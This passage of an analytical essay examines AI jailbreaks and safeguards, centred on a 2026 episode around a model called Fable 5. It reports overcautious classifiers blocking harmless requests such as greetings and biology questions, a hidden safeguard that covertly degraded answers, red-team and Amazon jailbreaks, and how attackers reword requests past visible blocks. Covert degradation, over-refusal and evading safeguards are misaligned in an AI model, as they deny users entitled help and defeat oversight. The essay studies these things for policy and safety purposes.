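The older research applies better to the bikini pictures. A man who wants a fake picture of a colleague but can't make one himself needs someone to answer his request. Closing a forum with 229,000 members takes away many people he could ask. It also means fewer people see the woman's photograph. If Reddit meant to protect these women, the ban could have succeeded even if every jailbreak survived on Discord.

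Reddit might have achieved some of this by removing the pictures and the people who posted them. Reddit reports that it removed 89.6% more private chat messages containing possible nonconsensual intimate media in the second half of 2025 than in the first half, thanks to a tool called StopNCII. But that tool recognises copies of images that victims have already reported, so it wouldn't catch a new fake. Moderators would have had to find new requests by reading the forum, and in the case of the woman in the sari, Reddit acted only after a journalist pointed out the request.

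The narrower approach would have spared members who had nothing to do with the pictures. They included people whose harmless requests a chatbot had refused, though nobody knows how many. They may now look for help with refusals on Discord or Telegram, where they are more likely to meet someone selling jailbreaks.

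## Claude Fable 5 in 2026: strict classifiers, a jailbreak and a government order

If one skilled person can supply thousands of others with a jailbreak, a provider has good reason to prepare for that person before releasing a model. Anthropic prepared by giving Claude Fable 5 its strongest safeguards yet. Within three days of the release, users had complained about blocked greetings, Anthropic had apologised for a hidden safeguard, and a government order over a jailbreak had taken the model offline.

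| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations |
| 10 June | Anthropic apologises for the hidden safeguard and promises to make it visible |
| 12 June | The US government restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter classifier for hacking |
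| 7 August | Anthropic loosens the classifier for biology |

### Why Anthropic was so strict

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In April Anthropic decided that an earlier model of this class, Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release, and offered it only to organisations that defend important software. Two months later it released Fable 5 to the public, with only the safeguards to prevent people from using similar abilities.

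Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for the two models, describes one test of those abilities, in which models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88%) with its safeguards off, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so a real attack would have been harder.

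The AI Security Institute also tested the model and judged that it could attack a small company's weakly protected network once it was inside. The Institute's test networks had no human defenders, which again makes the risk look somewhat greater than it would be in practice.

Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal labeled with a category, unless they have set up a fallback.

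The classifiers seem to work well against ordinary misuse. They flagged 407 of 410 attempts at another hacking test. Anthropic also reports that an outside tester it doesn't name sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, and that the model complied with none of them, even when the tester added one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. If that result holds up, much of what the open forums had collected was useless for such requests. The result doesn't cover attacks that unfold over a long conversation.

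The Institute's expert red team did better, finding a jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single questions about hacking. After roughly two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but couldn't reliably get a complete one. This was close to what Anthropic expected, since the company had hoped for safeguards that would withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. The Institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had been adapting its methods to a new kind of test.

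### Blocked greetings and biology questions

Anthropic warned at launch that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collected complaints from the first two days. Mike Famulare, who models infectious diseases at the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly all his sessions, including one where he had typed only "hello!". Immunologist Derya Unutmaz said it had flagged the word "cancer". Other users filed bug reports about editing a security architect's résumé and about laboratory management software.

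The 5% figure includes sessions that the classifiers were right to flag, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It is also an average. At that rate, someone who opened one session a day would see a flag about every three weeks, but Famulare saw one in almost every session. Biologists and security specialists presumably had far more than their share of the false positives, and they also had the most to gain from a stronger model.

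Falling back to Opus 4.8 made these errors less harmful than refusals would have been. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers ranked Fable 5 at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and considerably lower when they counted refusals as failures. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but still got the highest score recorded up to then. A researcher with a difficult problem loses the improvement they chose Fable 5 for, while someone who asks what protein is loses almost nothing by getting Opus 4.8's answer.

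Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### The hidden safeguard

The angriest reaction was to a safeguard that users couldn't see. On page 13 of a 319-page system card, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker help with developing advanced language models, including building the systems that train them. Anthropic would weaken the replies by methods such as altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations, and it wouldn't tell users when it did so.

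Anthropic worried about speeding up other companies that might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would also stop people who ignored the terms. It expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The reaction was much stronger than those numbers would suggest. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes critics including safety researchers who are normally sympathetic to the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own AI research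 while obstructing everyone else's.

Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that this safeguard bothered him more than the others because it wasn't visible. He thought the cybersecurity and biology filters could be frustrating, but that Anthropic was within its rights to use them and was being consistent. He asked why the company hadn't built a visible filter for AI research as well.

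The critics learned of the safeguard from the company's own document, and within hours many felt deceived. They aren't typical users, since they read system cards and several of them build AI models for a living. But any user who knows that a model may quietly give worse answers has reason to suspect every disappointing answer, even if the safeguard had nothing to do with it, so a company that hides a safeguard can lose the trust of many people the safeguard never affects.

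Late on 10 June Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. The restriction remained. Lambert gave the company credit for acting quickly but said the change didn't fully restore trust.

### Why visible safeguards block more harmless requests

Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," and making them robust takes time (Willison, 2026). It said a hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company now called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined the new classifiers.

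An attacker who sees a block notice knows that the wording failed and can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. The provider then has to block the milder-looking versions an attacker might try next, as well as the dangerous requests, and many harmless people write requests that look just like those milder versions.

Suppose a classifier scores every request for danger from 0 to 100, and plainly worded dangerous requests score above 80. A cutoff of 80 would stop them. But if an attacker can see which requests are blocked and reword them to score 20 points lower, the provider needs a cutoff of 60. Suppose also that, of a million harmless requests, 100 score above 80 and 2,000 score above 60. The lower cutoff then blocks 1,900 more harmless requests, even if no attacker ever rewords a request.

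Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a buffer, which the company calls a "safety margin". Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them should only get answers to requests of this kind. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. Many of the false positives were therefore deliberate, and these may have included some that users reported as bugs.

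This is the clearest statement from any provider in these cases of how expecting attackers makes a chatbot worse for everyone else. Users also lose some privacy because Anthropic expects attackers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to study and prevent jailbreaks, and admits that the policy has real downsides with customers.

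But the attackers Anthropic described at launch were people who could profit from cyberattacks and well-funded groups interested in dangerous biology, rather than hobbyists or users it had annoyed. Such people would attack the safeguards no matter how politely the model refused, as the rival account expects. So the episode supports the idea that providers burden everyone in response to attackers, but not the idea that refusals create the attackers.

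Hiding a safeguard also protects it less than Anthropic's explanation implies. An attacker who suspects that an answer is deliberately weak can ask another model the same question and compare the answers. Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, so serious competitors would have known to check.

### Amazon's report and the order

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called officials in the Trump administration and shared a report on a jailbreak of Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often consult the company about security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

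Axios relied on unnamed sources, but Anthropic later confirmed that researchers at Amazon, one of its business partners, had found the method. This jailbreak had the largest known consequences for ordinary users, but neither account connects it to a jailbreaking forum or to users frustrated by refusals.

The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying without success to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and wouldn't explain the threat. Both accounts may be true if the morning's talks also lacked detail.

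The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

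The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that the administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models.

### Was the order justified?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says that when it gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. It says every model it tried could write the demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

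Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software need to ask, and that a model that won't answer them leaves defenders worse off against attackers.

Anthropic also objected to withdrawing models over a single narrow jailbreak. It said no provider can currently prevent all such jailbreaks, so this standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

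The Center for AI Safety makes the best argument for the government. Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without its safeguards. If people could easily get past those safeguards, the public version might be nearly as dangerous as the version the company was holding back. An official gave Axios a similar reason for singling out Anthropic, saying no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. On this view, it doesn't matter much that Amazon's examples were minor, because the same method might have worked on something worse.

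Whether it would have worked is a technical question, and Anthropic's safety margin is meant to ensure that it wouldn't. The evidence on both sides is thin. Anthropic reports that the method exposed none of the model's distinctive hacking abilities, but the company had a lot of money at stake. The government published no evidence, and Anthropic says the order contained no details.

The AI Security Institute's findings seem at least as worrying as Amazon's, since its red team sometimes got several steps of an attack out of Fable 5. Anthropic had included those findings in the system card on launch day. According to a source close to Anthropic, the government had also known about the release in advance and hadn't objected. Amazon's report therefore seems to have added little beyond urgency and a caller whom officials took seriously.

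On 12 June, Anthropic said that nobody had disclosed to it a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result. That is difficult to reconcile with the several malicious steps in the same findings, unless the company excluded tests from before the launch or anything that a weaker model could also do.

A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by pausing the model or moving to fix the problem, instead of dismissing it as isolated. That might have worked, but a provider that can lose its main product over a minor jailbreak has a strong incentive to widen its safety margin even further and so block more harmless questions.

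### The return and its cost to programmers

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

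The 99% figure applies to one method that Anthropic knew about and trained the classifier to stop. It doesn't measure how well the classifier stops altered versions, some of which got past OpenAI's safeguard in late 2023. Fable 5's classifiers are much more sophisticated, so the comparison is only a reason for caution.

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes what users then reported on Reddit and elsewhere. In one case, a request to find unused lines in a program triggered a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. People writing in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble, and words such as "security" or "unsafe" in their files could be enough to trigger a switch. Programmers can rename files, but some Rust programs need the keyword "unsafe".

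These complaints come from people who chose to post them, and Anthropic hasn't said how much the number of false positives rose. But the change is a clear example of a jailbreak leading to a measure that burdens people who never tried one. According to Anthropic, the method had unlocked only routine defensive work that weaker models could already do. If that's right, programmers got a less useful model in return for very little safety, and the new classifier's main benefit was helping to get Fable 5 back online.

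Unlike AI Dungeon's players, these users knew when the system had flagged them, and most still got an answer. They responded with bug reports, angry posts and complaints. Neither Claburn nor *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes an organised effort by frustrated users to defeat the classifiers. There may still have been one, since a group with a working method would have kept quiet about it, and ZeroFox had already found people advertising Claude jailbreaks on Telegram in June.

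Some critics talked about leaving. Lambert wrote that Anthropic's actions had united and motivated his peers who build open models. The founder of Abliteration.ai, a service that removes models' safeguards, told Claburn he expected that people wouldn't accept companies' control over information in the long term. He stands to gain if he is right. Anthropic would be unable to monitor users who left for open models, just as AI Dungeon couldn't monitor the players who left for NovelAI.

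Anthropic also began a programme for security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it started drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon method is right, the method would score low on the first two. An agreed scale might have helped both sides in June, when officials and the company were arguing about the same report with no shared way to judge it.

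People claimed on social media that the government shut Fable 5 down a second time, on 2 July. That remains unconfirmed, and the notices on Anthropic's launch announcement record one suspension and one return.

### Loosening the biology classifier

At launch, Fable 5 passed almost every biology question to a weaker model. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a new classifier that had reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now help users understand symptoms, interpret laboratory results and study biology, and help doctors and nurses with more of their clinical work.

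To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. This took several weeks. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

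For a given classifier, catching more attackers means blocking more harmless people, but with more time Anthropic could build a classifier that was better at telling them apart. Some of the false positives in June therefore resulted from releasing the model early, at a time when Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic could have spared biologists the frustration by releasing the model later, but everyone else would have had to wait too.

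Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and ambiguous research, but it hasn't published how often dangerous requests got through before and after the change. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from the classifier being more precise and how much came from it being more lenient.

The case for strict classifiers is probably stronger in biology than in hacking. Anthropic's assessments suggest that Fable 5 without its safeguards could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. A dangerous request can also look exactly like a legitimate one. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the germ that causes the disease. Rewording the classifier's rules can't help it distinguish between two people who ask the same question for different reasons.

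For that reason Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, which by August was the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, work it had presented at launch as among the most promising uses of the technology.

Opus 5 may show another way to reduce false positives. Anthropic deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of its training, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that requests to Opus 5 fall back to an older model for cybersecurity reasons less often than requests to Fable 5 do. A model that is worse at hacking presumably needs less strict safeguards, but it would also be less useful to the defenders Moussouris was worried about.

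Anthropic has since introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professional biologists access to Claude models with looser biology safeguards. These safeguards depend on who is asking as well as what they ask, so a vetted virologist no longer has to word a question to satisfy a classifier. Vetting has drawbacks, as do the age checks on companion chatbots. A student or an amateur without an employer to vouch for them will probably find it harder to qualify and have to use the weaker model.

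## Contests, paid testers and disclosure

Providers let some professionals use a less restricted model after verifying them. They also use contests and bounties to invite jailbreakers to attack their safeguards. They pay those who succeed, hoping that jailbreakers will report what they find instead of posting it.

Contests should work best if the rival account is right, because people who enjoy beating filters can enjoy it just as much in a contest. They offer nothing to someone who wants help with an erotic story.

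### HackAPrompt and Gray Swan

HackAPrompt, a contest held in 2023, drew about 2,800 people from more than 50 countries, who wrote 600,000 prompts. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes its ten challenges. Each gave a language model a job, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, and contestants tried to make the model produce a different output chosen by the organisers. Tasks like translation let people practise defeating instructions without asking for anything dangerous, and they make the results easier to share. The organisers documented the prompts as a dataset for other researchers.

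Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs an online arena where people compete to attack models. Its Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship began on 7 September 2024 with $40,000 in bounties, according to an announcement by Mateusz Dziemian. Gray Swan also tested early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so contestants who do well in the arena are presumably showing their skills to potential employers.

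### Anthropic's public test

In 2024 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on a wide range of forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months on ten questions, and none found a method that worked on all ten. But the version they attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

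From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a newer version with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case.

Anthropic offered no money when the test began, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later decided to reward the other two successful participants, bringing the total to $55,000.

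The reported totals were 339 participants, about 3,700 hours of work and more than 300,000 chats, an average of about 11 hours per person. Pay averaged about $15 an hour, though nearly everyone earned nothing. The participant count probably leaves out people who tried the first question and failed, because 339 is also the number who passed it.

The test was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally try to fix a weakness once it noticed one.

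Willison was disappointed that the private round had looked only for a universal jailbreak, since a method that worked on some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. Anthropic's draft severity scale of July 2026 partly meets this objection, because Anthropic can raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if the output is dangerous enough.

### The later bounties

| Anthropic programme | Who could take part | Highest payment offered |
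| --- | --- | --- |
| Private round, 2024 | Invited testers | $15,000 |
| Public test, February 2025 | Anyone | $20,000 |
| Private round, May 2025 | Invited testers | $25,000 |
| Standing bounty, as of March 2026 | Accepted applicants | $35,000 |
| Hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5, from July 2026 | Anyone | Nothing |

The standing bounty covers universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants get free access to a model for testing and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's permission to publish jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", or to discuss the classifiers. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely, and it alone decides what a finding is worth.

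The Fable 5 programme has very different terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that participants sign no such agreement, may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. They attribute this openness to outside pressure after the government order that took Fable 5 offline in June, since biological threats are at least as serious as hacking. That is plausible, but Anthropic has a better reason for secrecy in biology, because nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen, while a software company can often repair a flaw before criminals use it.

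### Two jailbreakers in the Guardian

In April 2026 the Guardian reported on two jailbreakers with different relationships to AI companies. Valen Tagliabue tests models for AI laboratories and was the first person to pass all eight levels of Anthropic's public test. David McCarthy runs a Discord server of almost 9,000 members and objects to chatbots' filters.

Tagliabue described the emotional toll of the work. A tester who gets a model to write something horrible then has to read it. Contestants have to read such disturbing material too, but most will go unpaid, because a prize for the best jailbreak doesn't compensate the others, even those who spent a week on it.

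McCarthy's position is harder for a bounty programme to accommodate. Companies pay for jailbreaks to strengthen their filters, so someone who thinks the filters are already too strict would be helping to make them stricter. His server also has about 26 times as many members as Anthropic's public test had participants. Few of its members can expect to win a bounty, though many may only be there to read.

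### Pliny the Liberator

The jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator built a large following by publishing openly. Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*, a summary of a podcast interview, describes the Discord server associated with him as a grassroots community. In August 2025 OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, which anyone could download, and announced a $500,000 contest for finding new risks in them. Pliny announced his jailbreak of the models on X instead of reporting it privately to OpenAI, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025).

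He may not have turned down a prize, because a jailbreak might not have counted as a new risk. Keeping the jailbreak secret would also have achieved less than usual, since OpenAI couldn't fix copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

Pliny had tried Anthropic's public test that February and run into a fault in its interface. He then called on the company to release the data it was collecting. He had a point, because several hundred people had produced the data, nearly all of them unpaid, and other developers could have used it to improve their safeguards. But the successful chats contained detailed answers about chemical weapons. Anthropic might have released only the failed attempts, though even those could have shown attackers which approaches to skip.

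On 24 July 2026 Pliny said he had a universal jailbreak but would withhold it because he feared "more model bans". Six weeks earlier, the government had restricted Fable 5 in response to a jailbreak. No outside test appears to have confirmed Pliny's claim since. Such a claim is easy to make because nobody can check it, so he may simply have wanted attention.

If he meant it, the threat of losing a model changed his behaviour when the prospect of prize money hadn't. Jailbreakers need a working model as much as other users do. Some people making sexual images with Grok had also wanted to keep their methods private so the company wouldn't intervene.

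However, people who keep a jailbreak from the public don't necessarily report it to the provider. If Pliny's method works and he told nobody, the weakness is still there for someone else to find. Government bans could therefore reduce open publication without helping companies fix anything.

### Recruits and defectors

No one appears to have compared what participants posted publicly before and after they joined a bounty program, which would be the best way to find out whether bounties draw people away from open sharing. r/ChatGPTJailbreak grew about seventeenfold in the two years before its ban, while companies were holding these contests, so the contests didn't stop it from growing. It might have grown faster without them, and ChatGPT's own growth probably mattered much more.

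Contests could also train new jailbreakers by giving them practice. HackAPrompt's contestants wrote an average of 214 prompts each, though a few enthusiasts may account for much of the total. If a contest persuaded 50 people to stop posting jailbreaks but trained 2,000 beginners, and one beginner in 40 started posting, the number of people posting would be unchanged.

Even then, a public test could be worthwhile, because the provider learns about weaknesses it would otherwise have missed. Without Anthropic's test, the four successful participants might have found their methods later, on a model people relied on, and Anthropic might not have heard about them.

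Payment is probably most useful for competing with black-market buyers. Anthropic has argued that, without a legitimate channel that pays well, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on a black market. A $35,000 bounty gives that person an alternative. It appeals less to people who jailbreak for fun and recognition, as many early hobbyists did. They can post a discovery on X and reach an audience the same day, but participants accepted into the standing bounty can't show anyone what they found.

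The bounties may also make open forums riskier for the people who use them. Anthropic said in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it would accept reports of universal jailbreaks on biological threats that people had found on social media or forums. This helps Anthropic block dangerous methods quickly, but it also gives people who post jailbreaks another reason to move to private groups, since readers may report them.

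### Do secrecy terms deter researchers?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think capable testers may already be staying away. They cite Hacker News, a forum for programmers, where users largely criticized OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5. One user was interested in the subject but wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask." Others objected that OpenAI could reject a submission and leave its author unpaid and unable to discuss it.

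These comments show that some people dislike the terms, but not how many good applicants the terms put off. Some of the critics might never have applied. A count of researchers who refused to sign after OpenAI accepted them would be better evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also have a personal stake, as Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

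Only one of Anthropic's two current programmes requires secrecy. They also differ in subject and in whether they pay, so a difference in the number of reports they receive would be hard to attribute to secrecy.

Some secrecy is necessary, because criminals could use a jailbreak published before the company had fixed it. A ban on publication with no end date is much harder to justify, especially as Anthropic sets deadlines for publishing flaws it reports in other companies' software. For reports it sends from January 2027, it will publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic argues that a flaw one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it no longer expects a report to stay private for months.

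The same reasoning probably applies to jailbreaks. Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, already public techniques. If one person can find that many, others can presumably find some of the same ones, so silencing the first discoverer gives limited protection.

Anthropic could reply that fixing a chatbot is less final than fixing a program. In 2023, altered copies of old jailbreaks often got past OpenAI's new safeguard, and the original prompts would have helped anyone trying to write such copies. That justifies delaying disclosure longer for jailbreaks than for software flaws, but not indefinitely.

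Secrecy also affects how dangerous a jailbreak looks on Anthropic's draft scale. A public jailbreak gets the full score for how easily attackers could obtain it, while one that a trusted person is keeping confidential can get zero. The zero is reasonable as long as nobody else finds the same method, but it understates the danger if others are likely to.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which researchers would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set delay. They could also warn governments and other affected companies. This would give researchers some of the credit they now lose. A skilled attacker might still learn something from a general description, so the delay would need to depend on how dangerous the method is.

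### What software researchers have

Since 1988, people who find ordinary software flaws have been able to report them to an independent body, the CERT Coordination Center. The center contacts the affected companies, helps them agree on a period for repairs, and then publishes an advisory, so no single company can suppress the finding.

Security researchers also have some legal protection. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* reports that Katie Moussouris, who later criticised the Fable 5 order, helped renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export-control agreement among 42 countries. The negotiators secured exemptions that let researchers share information about software flaws across borders without criminal liability. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main American hacking law for security research done in good faith.

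Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. Anthropic's record on HackerOne, the website that handles its bounties, marks its former programme for ordinary security flaws as covered by a "gold standard" safe harbour. The record's field for an AI safe harbour is empty. That might only mean nobody filled it in, but it leaves researchers without a clear promise.

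Jailbreakers are in a weaker position because testing a chatbot for dangerous answers usually breaks the provider's rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that safe harbours may not protect them, since companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. A researcher could lose an account for finding a flaw even if nobody sues. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic thanks people who report flaws in good faith, but the policy mainly covers the security of its systems and users' data.

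Most providers also give jailbreakers nowhere to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had specific routes, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) notes that ChatGPT's general bug bounty doesn't accept jailbreaks, so OpenAI's route is separate.

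In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, saying some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

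They suggest that fear of lawsuits may also explain the silence, because records of reported dangers could help someone prove negligence. In a case like the Raines' lawsuit against OpenAI, a company that had received many such reports would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the misuse. But they don't show that this fear led any company to ignore a report.

Non-disclosure agreements have also become common in software bug bounties. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". An independent way to report problems with AI systems may be emerging. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends such reports into the CERT Coordination Center's process, though responding is still up to AI companies.

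### Harmless users

None of Anthropic's bounties pays for showing that a safeguard blocked a harmless request, so a contest's results can miss this problem. In the private round of 2024, the classifiers did perfectly by the contest's measure, but Anthropic considered them too likely to refuse harmless requests for practical use.

People with professional credentials have a growing alternative to getting around safeguards. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes a programme that Anthropic expanded in October 2026 to give vetted cybersecurity workers access with fewer safeguards. Researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for its first tier, which covers work such as malware analysis. Only organisations can apply for the tier that includes authorised attacks on their own or clients' systems. Programmers who trigger safeguards by accident,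 for example because a file contains the word "unsafe", are unlikely to apply to a security programme.

Other users can complain through feedback buttons, bug reports or social media, and Anthropic invites comments on its hacking safeguards by email. Complaints can have some effect. Anthropic loosened its biology classifier after biologists complained about Fable 5. But users who complain usually get neither a decision on the blocked request nor a payment.

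A provider could run a contest for false positives much like one for jailbreaks. Participants would submit harmless requests that the system had blocked, independent experts would confirm that they were harmless, and the provider would pay for those that revealed a new kind of error. People who object to the filters, as McCarthy does, could take part without helping to tighten them.

Such a contest would need some care, because a public list of Fable 5's false positives, for example, would help attackers see where Anthropic's safety margin lies. The provider could keep the exact requests private for a time and publish the number confirmed in each subject and the number fixed.
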